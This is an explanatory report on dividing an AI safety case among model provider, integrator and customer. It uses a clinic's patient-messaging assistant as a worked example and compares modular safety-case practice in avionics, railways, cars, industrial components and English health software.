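# Splitting one AI safety case across model provider, integrator and customer

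## What is a safety case, and who holds the facts for an AI one?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers write them for nuclear plants, railways, offshore oil platforms and military equipment. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl et al., 2024) proposes using them for the most capable ("frontier") AI models as well. It explains that the developer usually prepares the case before a major decision, an independent party reviews it, and a board or regulator uses it to decide.

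The use of safety cases began in the British nuclear industry in 1965, eight years after the reactor fire at Windscale. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) ties it to a move by regulators from checking compliance with detailed rules to setting goals and leaving operators to show how they met them, on the grounds that the people who design and run a plant know best how to make it safe. Offshore oil took up the method after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, and high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017, which killed 72 people.

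Proof that safety cases improve safety is harder to find. Habli and colleagues favour the method but concede that industries adopt it because it looks sensible, without conclusive evidence that it works. They also warn that it can become mere paperwork, a danger raised in the review of the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan in 2006.

The reasoning behind the method also assumes that somebody knows the whole system. This is often untrue for an AI product, because one company trains the model, a second builds a product around it, and a third uses that product.

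### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement that can be true or false. The top-level claim concerns the whole system, and everything else in the case exists to support it. Suppose a clinic wants an AI assistant to draft answers to patients' messages, with a nurse reading every draft before it goes out. A much simplified case for it might run like this:

- Top-level claim: at most 1 in 10,000 answers sent to patients contains a dangerous error about medicines.
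  - Sub-claim 1: at most 1 draft in 500 contains such an error. Evidence: pharmacists grade the assistant's drafts for several thousand old messages.
  - Sub-claim 2: nurses stop at least 19 in 20 of the dangerous drafts. Evidence: the clinic slips faulty drafts into the nurses' queue and counts how many get through.

Evidence is the material that establishes a fact, such as a test result or a log. The argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim. Here the argument is that an error reaches a patient only if the assistant writes it and the nurse then misses it, so the rate is at most 1/500 × 1/20, or 1/10,000.

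That calculation depends on assumptions, which are statements accepted as true without support. One is that the model behind the assistant stays the same after the pharmacists finish grading. Another is that nurses read as carefully on a busy Monday as they did during the trial. A third, which the multiplication requires, is that nurses are as good at spotting the assistant's own mistakes as they are at spotting the planted ones.

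A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step in the argument. An obvious defeater for the multiplication is that language models make fluent, plausible mistakes, which a nurse may find harder to notice than faults a colleague made up for a test. If nurses catch only half of these mistakes, as many as 1 answer in 1,000 could be dangerous, ten times the rate claimed, even though the pharmacists and the clinic reported their results correctly. Whoever wrote the case then has to find new evidence, change the system or weaken the claim. Reviewers search for defeaters. For *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), two people worked through every step of a case that Google DeepMind had published and marked their doubts on the argument itself.

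Real cases run to many pages, so writers often draw the argument as a diagram. In Goal Structuring Notation, the diagram is a tree of claims, called "goals", with the strategy for breaking down each goal and with items of evidence, called "solutions", at the bottom. Separate symbols for context, assumptions and justifications are attached to the side of the goal or strategy they qualify. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the other common notation, Claims, Arguments, Evidence. This notation has three kinds of node, and an argument node sits between a claim and whatever supports it.

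*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises a published AI template that leaves out that middle node, so the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence. A reader sees test scores and a conclusion, and has to guess how the scores support the conclusion.

### Who can see what

The model provider trains a general-purpose model and supplies it to others. It has the weights (the learned numbers that determine how the model responds), the training records, and the results of its own tests. If it runs the model on its own servers, it may also see some of the traffic, as far as contracts and privacy law allow. It mostly lacks knowledge of how the model will be used. Habli and colleagues define a general-purpose model as one that its developer creates without explicitly considering the final system, so a provider that wants to test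 for real use has to guess what that use will be. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), for instance, the company's testers try to add suitable software and computing power to a model to assess the systems that people will probably build with it.

The integrator builds the product or service around the model. In the clinic's case, it writes the standing instructions (the prompt), connects tools such as a lookup in patient records, filters what goes in and out, and decides which actions the model may take. The integrator can log every draft and every lookup, but it can usually only probe the model from outside, and the model may change without its consent. Lee and colleagues point out that when a third party maintains the model, the system's owner may not control updates and so cannot freeze the configuration that the safety case covers.

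The customer, which EU law calls the deployer, uses the product for its own tasks and with its own people. The clinic has the patients, their messages and the nurses. It knows how many minutes a nurse gets for each draft, and it is likely to be the first to hear when a patient takes the wrong dose. It usually cannot read the integrator's prompt, let alone the provider's training records.

The figure of 1 in 500 in sub-claim 1 depends on all three parties, though it reads like a fact about the model alone. The pharmacists graded drafts that the provider's model wrote, under the integrator's prompt, in answer to the clinic's messages. A change by any one of the three can make the figure wrong without the other two noticing.

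Dividing the roles among three separate companies is a simplification. One firm may fill two of the roles, or all of them. OpenAI, for example, trains models and also runs a chatbot on them. Other supply chains are much longer. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) started from 36 model developers and used a language model to extract business relationships from more than 13,000 public documents. It found about 9,700 organisations and other actors, including chip makers, cloud companies and data-labelling firms. The paper describes the result as a network rather than a line, because a company can be a supplier in one relationship and a buyer in another. The count is incomplete, since private deals leave no public documents to search.

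In safety law, a duty holder is a person or organisation with a named legal duty for safety. A coordinator is the duty holder whose task is to make the others' safety work fit together. Holding the facts does not by itself make someone a duty holder.

### What AI developers do now

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (November 2025) judged that developers had made only limited use of safety cases and that experts still disputed whether the method suits general-purpose AI. Their *International AI Safety Report* is a review of the evidence with advisers from 30 countries. Several leading developers referred to safety cases in their safety frameworks, the company policies for testing and controlling their most capable models. At least 12 companies had published or announced such a framework. A framework is weaker than a safety case because it sets out what a company intends to do with its models in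 general, while a safety case has to show that one particular system is safe enough.

Of the large developers, Google has made the most explicit commitment to writing safety cases. In February 2025 Google DeepMind (2025) announced that it would write one when a model reached a "critical capability level", a threshold at which the model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without safeguards. A corporate governance body would have to approve the case before general release. In the April 2026 version of the framework, a "supplemental safety case" informs the assessment of the risk that remains with safeguards in place. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much such documents influence decisions in practice. The external reviewers of DeepMind's published case could not establish whether it had played any part in the decision to deploy the model.

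Anthropic has taken a different approach. An earlier version of its policy required an "affirmative case" once a model crossed a threshold for automating AI research. In it, the company had to identify the main risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explain how it had reduced them. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic published a complete rewrite, which introduced Risk Reports covering all its deployed models. It expects to issue one every three to six months. The July version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), recommends that developers across the industry make "a strong argument" for safety at each of several thresholds, but the company declines to commit to following these recommendations unilaterally. Outside review of the reports is not automatic. Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the trust that helps govern Anthropic had the power to request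 a review of the August 2026 report but had not used it.

The newest statement is OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026. OpenAI wants developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that they will be difficult to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each level of capability brings new complexity.

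These commitments mainly serve the developer's own decisions about training or releasing a model, not a customer's decisions, such as whether a clinic should let an AI assistant write to its patients. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) works through the decision of a hypothetical robotics company that wants an AI coding agent to write code for robots working beside people. It concludes that customers would benefit from a component safety case, a safety case for a part that one company supplies to others, valid only under stated assumptions about how the part is used. It also finds that frontier developers do not currently offer one.

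Safety cases in older industries often contain separate analyses of components and of the whole system. Habli and colleagues have sketched an AI version, a single case with one argument for the general-purpose model and another for the system around it. Feakins and colleagues are more wary of dividing the argument, and object to proposals for cases that cover only one stage of development, such as a "pretraining safety case", because the stages affect one another and the strength of a safety case is that it looks at the system as a whole.

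Their objection concerns stages of work that may all take place inside one company, where an engineer with a doubt can ask a colleague. Between companies, trade secrets and commercial contracts hinder such questions, and each party would need a safety contract, which records what the others guarantee and on what assumptions. Suppose the provider signs for the model, the integrator for the product and the clinic for its nurses, each honestly and on good evidence. Can the three signed parts together justify the claim about the patients when no signer could have checked it alone?

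## How can a safety argument be divided and still hold?

Aircraft engineers met this problem about 25 years ago. Each function on an aircraft, such as the autopilot, used to have its own computer. In a newer design, integrated modular avionics, several functions share computers, and engineers can add, move or replace functions during the aircraft's life. A safety case for one fixed configuration becomes invalid after the first change, and there are too many possible configurations to write a case for each. Tim Kelly (2001), in *Concepts and Principles of Compositional Safety Case Construction*, proposed dividing the safety case to match the parts of the system, so that a change to one part would affect only the matching part of the argument. Kelly also advised that the divisions follow the boundaries between the companies doing the work.

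### Modules and their interfaces

A module is a piece of a safety case with its own claims, argument, evidence and context. The context is the set of conditions within which the argument applies, such as the intended use. Outsiders work from the module's interface, a public list with seven kinds of entry:

- the claims that the module supports and offers to others;
- the evidence in it;
- its context;
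- the claims that it needs but leaves to some other module, perhaps one that nobody has written yet;
- the claims, the evidence and the context (three separate entries) that it borrows from other modules by name.

A module's intermediate claims may stay private, but its evidence and context must be public, however deep in the argument they sit, because two modules can rely on contradictory evidence or context. Kelly gives the example of one argument that holds between 10 and 20 °C and another that holds between 20 and 30 °C. Each may be sound, but the two overlap only at exactly 20 °C. Kelly also cites the Ariane 5 rocket, where hidden assumptions made reusing a component unsafe.

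To use a claim proved in another module, an author draws an "away goal", a box containing the claim and the name of that module. The clinic's module could include an away goal with the claim "at most 1 draft in 500 contains a dangerous error" and the name of the integrator's module.

Joining two modules takes three checks. Engineers match a claim one module needs with a claim the other offers. They check that the evidence and context of the two modules are consistent. Finally, they confirm that every borrowed item exists in the module named as its source. Kelly admits that the consistency check is hard to carry out, though easy to state. For instance, a test result in one module may depend on two parts being independent, while a system model in the other shows a link between them.

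The engineers then record the match in a safety contract. Kelly's version is a table of the participating modules, the matched claims, the context and evidence that the parties consider consistent, and the borrowed items. A company can rewrite the inside of its module without affecting the others, as long as it still meets its side of the contract. For the same reason, Kelly recommends asking another party for a result rather than a method. For example, the clinic should ask for a maximum error rate and let the integrator choose the filter.

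### A trial on an aircraft's mission computer

The Industrial Avionics Working Group, a consortium of aerospace companies in Britain that includes BAE Systems, tried the method with funding from the Ministry of Defence. Fenn, Hawkins and colleagues describe the trial in *The Who, Where, How, Why and When of Modular and Incremental Certification*. The group wrote a modular case for the mission computer software on an aircraft that the ministry was buying, while the project team wrote an ordinary safety case. The group hoped to reduce the cost of certifying changes, which depended on the size of the system rather than the size of the change. For many changes, certifying the altered system cost about as much as certifying it the first time, or more.

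Fenn, Hawkins and colleagues describe three problems with the contract tables in *Safety Case Composition Using Contracts*. Engineers were unsure what to put in them. The tables were also separate from the diagrams of the argument, so a reader of the diagrams could not see the links between modules. Finally, the tables had room for the claim needed and the claim offered, but not for why the offered claim supports the needed one.

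The group's own example shows why that reason matters. The safety argument for the application software depended on the claim that the computer's architecture prevents unwanted communication between applications. The argument for the architecture included a claim about partitioning, the mechanism that keeps programs apart on a shared computer. Several levels down, the partitioning argument covered only two named partitions. Because the two claims look like a match, a row that simply paired them could easily hide that limit.

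The group therefore turned the contract into a small argument module. The needed claim is at the top, the offered claims are at the bottom, and the reasoning, its justification and all the relevant context are in between. Each module now refers to the contract instead of directly to a supplier's module, so changing suppliers requires rewriting the contract but nothing on the customer's side.

Fenn and colleagues also relaxed the demand for matching context, since teams in different fields never describe their conditions in the same terms. The operating system's developers may refer to modes unknown to the application's developers. Under the revised rule, the offered claim must satisfy the needed claim in the needed claim's own context, and it must be possible for all the contexts to be true at once. Showing even this remained a complex problem that needed more work.

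The trial showed that a modular case for this kind of computer is feasible. It did not test the promised saving, because the group was still developing its method for re-certifying a system after a change. Modules about individual parts often contained only claims about guaranteed properties, with no claim about safety. The safety argument appeared when the integrator combined the modules. Similarly, an AI model provider could guarantee an error rate on a described set of inputs without claiming to know the hazards of an unfamiliar clinic.

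### The logic of joining two contracts

A contract can be written as a pair (A, G): if the assumptions A hold, the guarantee G holds. When A is false, the contract promises nothing. Suppose that the companies behind the clinic's assistant sign these two:

- **Provider (A₁, G₁).** A₁: patients write in English. G₁: at most 1 in 50 of the model's raw drafts contains a dangerous error about medicines.
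- **Integrator (A₂, G₂).** A₂: at most 1 in 40 raw drafts contains such an error, and the filter's list of medicines is up to date. G₂: after filtering, at most 1 in 500 of the original drafts reaches a nurse with such an error.

The integrator's figure rests on a filter that stops 92 per cent of dangerous drafts, since 1/40 × 0.08 = 1/500. Joining the contracts takes five steps:

1. Each company proves its own contract. The provider shows that A₁ implies G₁, and the integrator shows that A₂ implies G₂.
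2. The integrator splits A₂ into the part that the provider should supply, N (the error rate), and the remainder, E₂ (the up-to-date list).
3. Somebody proves that G₁ implies N. The numbers fit, because 1 in 50 is less than 1 in 40. The meanings have to fit as well: both companies must count the same things as dangerous errors, and the provider's figure must apply to drafts written under the integrator's prompt.
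4. Somebody takes charge of A₁. Neither company controls the language in which patients write, so A₁ stays on the list of assumptions.
5. Somebody shows that A₁ and E₂ can hold together. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a contract with contradictory assumptions is valid and worthless.

In the proof, A₁ implies G₁, G₁ implies N, N and E₂ together make up A₂, and A₂ implies G₂. The joined contract therefore assumes A₁ and E₂ and guarantees G₁ and G₂. The clinic can join this contract to one about its nurses in the same way. A further proof must show that all the guarantees together imply the top-level claim about patients. The clinic takes on every assumption that the two suppliers leave open, even if nobody there has read it.

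### When each side relies on the other

The chain above runs in one direction, but a divided argument can also be circular. Let F stand for "the integrator's filter keeps manipulative messages away from the model" and R for "the model rarely errs". The provider proves that F implies R. The integrator uses the same model to power the filter, so it can prove only that R implies F. Both proofs may be correct, and each company may believe that the other has dealt with the problem. But both implications also hold if the filter is useless and the model errs often, so the proofs establish only that F and R are either both true or both false.

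Companies can rely on each other without this kind of circularity. Kelly points out that two modules can support each other through separate branches of the argument. For example, the provider may depend on the integrator for filtering while the integrator depends on the provider for notice of new model versions, and no claim supports itself. Checking for circularity means tracing which claims depend on which.

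If two parties' claims really do depend on each other, the simplest fix is for one party to prove its claim without relying on the other's. The integrator could build the filter from ordinary software, or show that the filter works even when the model often makes errors.

A circular argument can also be made sound by ordering its assumptions in time. Suppose the provider proves that the model behaves at any step if the filter has worked at every earlier step, and the integrator proves that the filter works at any step if the model has behaved at every earlier step. If both are in order at the first step, they are in order at the second, then the third, and so on. John Rushby (2001), in *Modular Certification*, warns that circular arguments between components can be unsound and recommends a rule by the computer scientist Kenneth McMillan, which Rushby had verified with a mechanical proof checker.

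This kind of induction needs guarantees that hold every time, so guarantees that rarely fail are not enough. If the link from one day to the next has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, the chance of at least one break in 250 working days can be as high as 25 per cent. After a break, neither contract gives any reason to expect a recovery.

### When a neighbour fails

Rushby's larger point is that ordinary contracts describe normal operation, while certification has to show that nothing goes badly wrong when other things are already going wrong. In the example of Concorde's tyres, the normal interfaces with the aircraft were mechanical, because the tyres carried its weight, and thermal, because they gave off heat after the wheels retracted. Neither interface covered the possibility that a disintegrating tyre would pierce a fuel tank in the wing. The same tyre might pose no such danger on another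 aircraft, and the only way to find out is to examine the tyre and the aircraft together.

Rushby accepted this as proof that modular certification is infeasible in its most general form, and looked for a narrower form that could work. That form covers programs that share a computer but are strictly partitioned, so that a faulty program can harm another only by sending it bad data or doing its own job badly. Something outside the programs has to enforce the partitions, because a failed program might not respect them.

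Within those limits, each component gets a series of contracts. Level 0 is normal operation, and higher levels are progressively worse. If a component has internal faults of severity *i*, and all its neighbours deliver level *i* or better, it must also deliver level *i* or better. This rule prevents a domino effect, in which one component's lapse degrades a second, whose lapse then degrades the first further.

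Medawar, Scholle and Šljivo, in *Cooperative Safety Critical CPS Platooning in SafeCOP*, give a concrete set of such contracts for trucks that drive close together by exchanging data over radio:

| Condition | Minimum gap to the truck ahead |
|---|---|
| Radio data late or missing no more than 3 times a second | 5 m |
| Late or missing 3 to 6 times a second | 10 m |
| Late or missing more than 6 times a second, own sensors working | 20 m |
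| Own sensors also unreliable | 30 m |

The figures come from a design study. Medawar and colleagues call such contracts inherently incomplete because nobody can test every future vehicle, road and type of weather. They add software that checks the contracts while the trucks are moving.

The clinic needs a similar ladder. If the filter stops responding, the assistant could withhold its drafts. If the model's error rate rises above 1 in 40, nurses could write the answers themselves. If the provider guarantees only an error rate of 1 in 50, the integrator has no plan for what to do if an update triples that rate.

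### Does safety compose at all?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, is the best-known critic of the inference that a system is safe because its parts are safe. *System safety* (2018) quotes her account that the discipline of system safety arose because standard safety engineering failed on complex new defence systems, where problems in how components interacted went unnoticed until they caused losses. Leveson's *A Systems Approach to Safety and Cybersecurity* defines a hazard as a system state that leads to a loss when combined with worst-case conditions in the environment. A supplier who does not know the environment therefore cannot list the hazards. For example, whether the sentence "Take two tablets" is harmless or lethal depends on the patient who reads it.

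Leveson's critique in *Engineering a Safer World* starts with the confusion between safety and reliability. A reliable part meets its specification, but an accident can happen even when every part does. If the assistant summarises a record correctly and the nurse follows the clinic's procedure for checking summaries, a patient can still be harmed because the record was out of date and nobody was responsible for checking its age.

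In 2001, Kelly called it a misconception that modular safety cases cannot deal with the behaviour of the whole. The modules for individual parts are not expected to form a complete argument. The safety case also needs modules about combinations and interactions. These contain interface claims, which are about how the parts behave together and cannot be established by any single part's evidence. An example is "Nurses catch this model's real mistakes as often as they catch planted ones." Neither the provider's tests nor the clinic's trial with mistakes that a colleague made up can support this claim.

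Under this reply, most of the objection still holds. Safe parts do not guarantee a safe system, and somebody has to study the whole. That person may also miss important interactions. An engineer who had never imagined a tyre piercing a fuel tank would have left it out of the interaction module too. The remaining claim is only that later changes should need less work after one thorough study of the whole.

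How much of the safety argument needs revision depends on the change. Kelly gives three examples with two applications on a shared computer. If engineers rewrite one application and it still meets its obligations, only its own module needs revision. If they change how it interacts with the other application, the interaction module also needs review. If they change how the computer manages memory, every module may be affected, including the top-level one.

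Partitioning keeps many avionics changes in the first group. *Architectural considerations in the certification of modular systems* (Bate and Kelly, 2003) states that the approach relies on this separation. AI products usually have much less of it. The integrator's instructions, the patient's message and the retrieved records all reach the model as text, and any of them can change how it treats the others. A new model version is closer to the change in memory management than to the rewritten application.

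The two camps are closer on design than their dispute suggests. *Beyond Normal Accidents* (2026) ranks decoupling and removing needless complexity above redundancy and protection systems, and Rushby says that modular certification is practical only if components do not depend on each other in strong or complex ways. For example, an assistant that can only read patients' records needs fewer interface claims than one that can also alter them.

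### What carries over to AI

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) applies this logic to AI agents that spend money, book hotels or send documents for somebody else. The agent must supply a mathematical proof that each action stays within the agreed limits, and a separate program checks the proof before the agent can act. The guarantee therefore holds even if the agent is careless or hostile.

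Developers build such a system from modules, for example one for payments and one for bookings. Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the modules' separate guarantees carry over to the combination if running them together causes no effects beyond those that each module's own proof allowed for. This condition is a formal version of an interface claim, and it also covers effects on a module that is idle. A merchant may charge an earlier payment while a booking is under way, so the payment module's proof has to allow for that.

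Even here, proving the parts does not prove the top-level claim. A travel contract might require a flight and a hotel but fail to require matching dates, and every step towards a useless trip would pass the check. Checking whether the clauses together give the protection people wanted requires looking at the whole contract. For each remaining assumption, Ciliberto and colleagues propose that the parties prove it, make a named party responsible for it, reduce the risk with tests or monitoring, or knowingly accept the risk. They add that promising to answer for a failure does not replace evidence that the failure will not happen.

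For the clinic, this method could guarantee that no answer goes out without a nurse's recorded approval, but not that a draft is free of dangerous errors, because no formula defines a dangerous error. Guarantees about a model's answers are statistical and are harder to combine.

Zhao, in *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, tries to have software compute an assembled system's score by applying rules to the machine-readable scores of its components. For example, when a collection of 8,000 documents that is 95 per cent accurate absorbs 2,000 that are 80 per cent accurate, the rule is to take a weighted average, which is 92 per cent. That figure is right for the collection but not necessarily for a chatbot's answers, since users may ask mostly about the less accurate documents.

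Another of Zhao's rules is less reliable. When two models vote, it takes the lower of their robustness scores as a conservative estimate, so scores of 0.8 and 0.6 give 0.6. But if the system needs both models to be right, 0.6 is the best possible result. If the two never fail on the same input, both are right only 40 per cent of the time. Zhao illustrates the method with a single chatbot and acknowledges that it works best with evidence that is quantifiable and certain. The method's most useful feature may be its monitoring. In the example, the software restores the previous version if the live error rate rises above 4 per cent.

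The clinic's contracts have similar weaknesses. Suppose the provider's error rate of 1 in 50 is an average over its test messages. Routine messages made up 90 per cent of the test, with errors in 1 per cent of drafts, and messages about doses made up the other 10 per cent, with errors in 11 per cent. If half of the clinic's messages are about doses, its error rate is 6 per cent, far above the 1 in 40 (2.5 per cent) that the integrator assumed. The provider told the truth, but A₁ should have specified the mix of messages as well as the language.

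The same doubt applies to the filter's 92 per cent, because that figure has to hold for the errors this model makes, and AI components can fail together. Confidence also falls along the chain. If each of three contracts rests on a test with 95 per cent confidence, the confidence that all three are correct could be as low as 85 per cent.

A single test of the assembled product, on the clinic's own messages and with its own nurses, would avoid these problems, but it would have to be very large. To show with 95 per cent confidence that at most 1 answer in 10,000 is dangerous, the clinic would need about 30,000 answers in a row without a dangerous error. To show at most 1 in 500 for the drafts alone, it would need about 1,500. Dividing the argument makes the testing practical, but the clinic then has to establish the interface claims.

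## How do other industries pass on a partial safety case?

Railways, carmakers, machine builders and English hospitals all buy equipment that comes with part of a safety argument. The supplier argues that the equipment is safe if certain conditions hold, and the buyer has to meet those conditions or find somebody who can. These conditions are assumptions of use, although each industry has its own name for them. The arrangements differ in how much the supplier knows about the buyer and whether anybody checks what the buyer does about the conditions.

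### Railway signalling

The European standard EN 50129 covers the electronic systems that control trains. Its newest edition, BSI's *Railway Application* (2026), appeared in May 2026, and the 2018 edition remains in use until May 2029. The standard has three kinds of safety case:

- A generic product safety case covers a device that many railways could install. The manufacturer normally writes it.
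- A generic application safety case covers a class of uses, such as signalling set up for one country's operating rules. This is usually the work of a signalling company.
- A specific application safety case covers one installation, with its own track layout and data. The project that builds the line is responsible for it.

Safety cases for generic products and generic applications are meant for reuse. BSI explains that railway bodies in different countries need to accept each other's approvals of these, but not of individual installations. Ireland's rail regulator, the CRR, makes the same distinction in its template for applicants. Only a safety case for the specific project can support an authorisation, and generic cases can only back it up.

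Lists of safety-related application conditions link the three levels. The 2003 edition of EN 50129 requires a safety case that depends on another to show, for every condition in the other case, that it either fulfils the condition or carries it forward into its own list.

For example, suppose a manufacturer sells an axle counter, which counts the wheels that enter and leave a stretch of track and reports the track clear when the two numbers match. After a power cut, somebody has to reset the count to zero. If a train is standing on the track at the time, the counter will report the occupied track as clear, and the signalling may send a second train into it. The manufacturer therefore needs a condition that nobody may reset the counter without first establishing that the track is empty.

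1. The manufacturer cannot fulfil this condition, because a counter that has lost its count has no other way to detect a train. The condition goes into the generic product safety case.
2. The signalling company fulfils most of it by design. After a reset, its system keeps treating the section as occupied until one train has crossed it slowly, with the driver watching the track ahead. Somebody still has to authorise that train and warn the driver, so a narrower condition goes into the generic application case.
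3. The project team confirms that every section on the new line uses this setting. It finds one siding where no train can run right through, so a member of staff will have to walk the track instead. The specific application case now has two conditions, one for signallers and one for track staff.
4. The operator accepts both, writes them into its rule book and trains its people. From here on, the evidence consists of training records and audits.

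If the operator had nobody to walk the track, it could refuse the second condition, and the project would have to change the design.

Crossrail, the company that built London's Elizabeth line, accepted 15 product safety cases and 48 safety justifications from contractors, and wrote 40 justifications of its own to combine them into an argument for the whole railway (Zerkani, 2023, *System Safety for Complex Projects*). All the contractors recorded their hazards in one shared database. When one contractor passed a hazard or a control measure to another, the database linked the two records, and the company that accepted it had to supply the evidence. If the designers could not fix something, a panel transferred it to the future operators, who agreed to more than 3,500 actions (Zerkani, 2023).

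Zerkani, who led this work, considers it a success but acknowledges the burden. Identifying the hazards took months and in some cases years. Crossrail realised how many issues would remain open at each milestone only after it had held many reviews, and it eventually closed more than 600 dependencies between safety documents. Some documents went through six levels of review, and staff sometimes felt that there were too many reviewers and that the process was disjointed. The figure of 3,500 also counts only what the operators agreed to do, not whether a signaller still does it years later.

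In *Safety-Related Application Conditions*, Bitsch, Feucht and Gough (2009) outline how Thales Rail Signalling Solutions managed application conditions, and warn that these can be too numerous to manage or so restrictive that they obstruct the use of the product. Conditions can also create hazards when they are worded so ambiguously that nobody takes the intended measure. Given the condition "The section must be clear before a reset", for example, a signaller may assume that the technician has looked, while the technician assumes that the signaller has.

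The client that buys the whole system also has a part in the safety case. One morning in October 2017, the signalling system on the Cambrian Coast line in Wales failed to send temporary speed restrictions to four trains. According to *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019), one train approached a level crossing at 80 km/h where the limit was 30 km/h, though no accident followed. The subsequent recommendations covered the client as well as its suppliers, and called for a process in which the client documents the safety justification it expects from each supplier and makes the evidence traceable throughout the project.

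### Cars

ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronics in road vehicles, has separate arrangements for suppliers who know which car they are working on and those who do not.

When a carmaker orders a part from a supplier, such as a braking system for a new car, the two companies sign a development interface agreement. It names a safety manager on each side, lists the safety activities each company will carry out, and sets out which documents they will exchange. The carmaker analyses the vehicle's hazards and gives the supplier safety requirements. The supplier provides the system with evidence that it meets those requirements, and the carmaker uses that evidence in its safety argument for the vehicle.

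A chip maker often has no particular car in mind. It can then develop its chip as a "safety element out of context", which means assuming the requirements a future customer is likely to have. These include one of ISO 26262's four levels of rigour, from A to D. The right level depends on how badly people could be hurt, how often the dangerous situation arises and how well a driver could control it. These factors depend on the vehicle, so the chip maker can only assume a level and build to it. For the same reason, an element out of context can be a chip, a piece of software or a subsystem, but never a complete function of the car.

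The chip maker hands over its assumptions along with the chip, and the customer compares them with the real design. Suppose the chip maker assumed that a separate circuit would cut the power within 10 milliseconds if the chip stopped responding, but a steering supplier's circuit takes 50. The supplier can fit a faster circuit, show that the steering stays safe for 50 milliseconds, or ask the chip maker to change the chip. It may not copy the chip maker's conclusion into its own safety case without resolving the mismatch.

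### Industrial components

IEC 61508 is the general standard for safety-related electronics, and EN 50129 is its counterpart for railway signalling. Under IEC 61508, the maker of a component such as a pressure sensor supplies a safety manual, which is less than a full safety case. The manual identifies the exact hardware and software version, describes what the component does, and lists how it can fail and how often. It also limits how customers may use the component and specifies how often they must test it.

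The company that builds the complete safety system uses these figures in its own calculation. Suppose the sensor fails in a dangerous and unnoticed way once in a million hours on average, and that a test finds any such failure. The chance that the sensor has failed is close to zero just after a test and grows steadily until the next one, so on average it is about the failure rate multiplied by half the time between tests. With a test every year (8,760 hours), that comes to 0.000001 × 4,380, or about 0.4 per cent. If the plant tests only every five years, the figure rises to about 2.2 per cent, which moves the same sensor down a whole band on the standard's scale of safety levels.

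Many of the conditions in such manuals are ordinary instructions to the buyer. *Safety conditions*, from the drive manufacturer SEW-Eurodrive, sets mandatory requirements for approved devices, installation, external safety controllers, startup and operation. The machine builder must also carry out a risk assessment of the whole machine, because each of the drive's safety functions is useful only as part of a larger one.

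Some components come without any such document because their makers never intended them for safety work. *Contract-Based Justification for COTS Component within Safety-Critical Applications* (Ye and Kelly, 2004) addresses this problem from the buyer's side. Its example is software, built on an ordinary commercial database, that advises engineers whether a military aircraft with faulty equipment may still fly. The buyer first works out what the database has to do and how each operation could fail, which in this example gave five operations and 15 ways to fail.

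Thirteen of the failures, such as returning the wrong record, could lead the software to understate the risk, and in the worst case an aircraft could crash. The other two, a late answer and no answer, were not safety hazards, because engineers would go back to their manual procedures. A database company could not have made this distinction, because for many of its customers a database that gives no answer is a disaster.

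With this list, the buyer can compare its needs with what the evidence about a particular database supports. Where the evidence falls short, the buyer has to add protection elsewhere in the system. Ye and Kelly propose recording the result in a safety contract, partly so the buyer can check whether it still holds when the seller releases an upgrade.

### Health software in England

Two English standards divide the safety work on health software between the manufacturer and the organisation that uses it. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer, and DCB0160 applies to the hospital or other organisation that deploys the software. Each organisation appoints a clinical safety officer, a clinician trained in digital safety, and writes its own safety case. The manufacturer's case covers the product and can be used for every customer, but each hospital needs its own because the same software may be safe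 on one ward and dangerous on another.

NHS England's *Clinical Safety* requires manufacturers to provide a risk management plan, a safety case report and a hazard log for systems that NHS England itself assures. Customers can build on these documents. The hospital has to identify and deal with the risks in its own setting, and check again when the software changes.

The clinic with the AI assistant would fit this scheme awkwardly. The integrator would be the manufacturer and the clinic would be the user, which leaves no separate role for the model provider. The integrator would have to write about the hazards of a model it cannot inspect.

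There is unusually good evidence on how often people follow these standards. In early 2025 Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues, in *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*, sent freedom-of-information requests to 239 National Health Service organisations, and 204 replied. Those that could give a number reported 14,747 deployments, counting a product once for each organisation that used it. The safety cases on record were as follows:

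| Safety cases on record | Share of deployments |
|---|---|
| Manufacturer's and hospital's | 17.3% |
| Manufacturer's only | 8.7% |
| Hospital's only | 4.6% |
| Neither | 70.1% |

The shares add up to slightly more than 100 per cent because not every organisation answered every question.

About a quarter of deployments had a manufacturer's case, and roughly two-thirds of those had a hospital's case as well. In most of the deployments that lacked one or both, the process never seems to have started. One organisation said that it did not ask for the manufacturer's case when buying software, because suppliers should provide it by default, and that it did not record whether they had. Another reviewed its older systems only after a serious incident or when somebody changed them. A third organisation had asked some suppliers for their case and found that they had none.

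Software with a missing record may still be safe, and someone may even have assessed it. The organisations reported their own figures and disagreed about what to count, so some hospital trusts listed three products and others more than 1,000. Two of the four authors also sell clinical safety services. But the situation could be worse than the table suggests, because Oskrochi and colleagues did not assess the quality of the safety cases. They know of some that were lightly edited templates and others that a hospital had taken from elsewhere without adapting them. Safety officers typically qualify after 9 to 12 hours of training.

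Full compliance is possible, at least on a modest scale. Thirteen organisations had both safety cases for every product they used, and the largest had 50.

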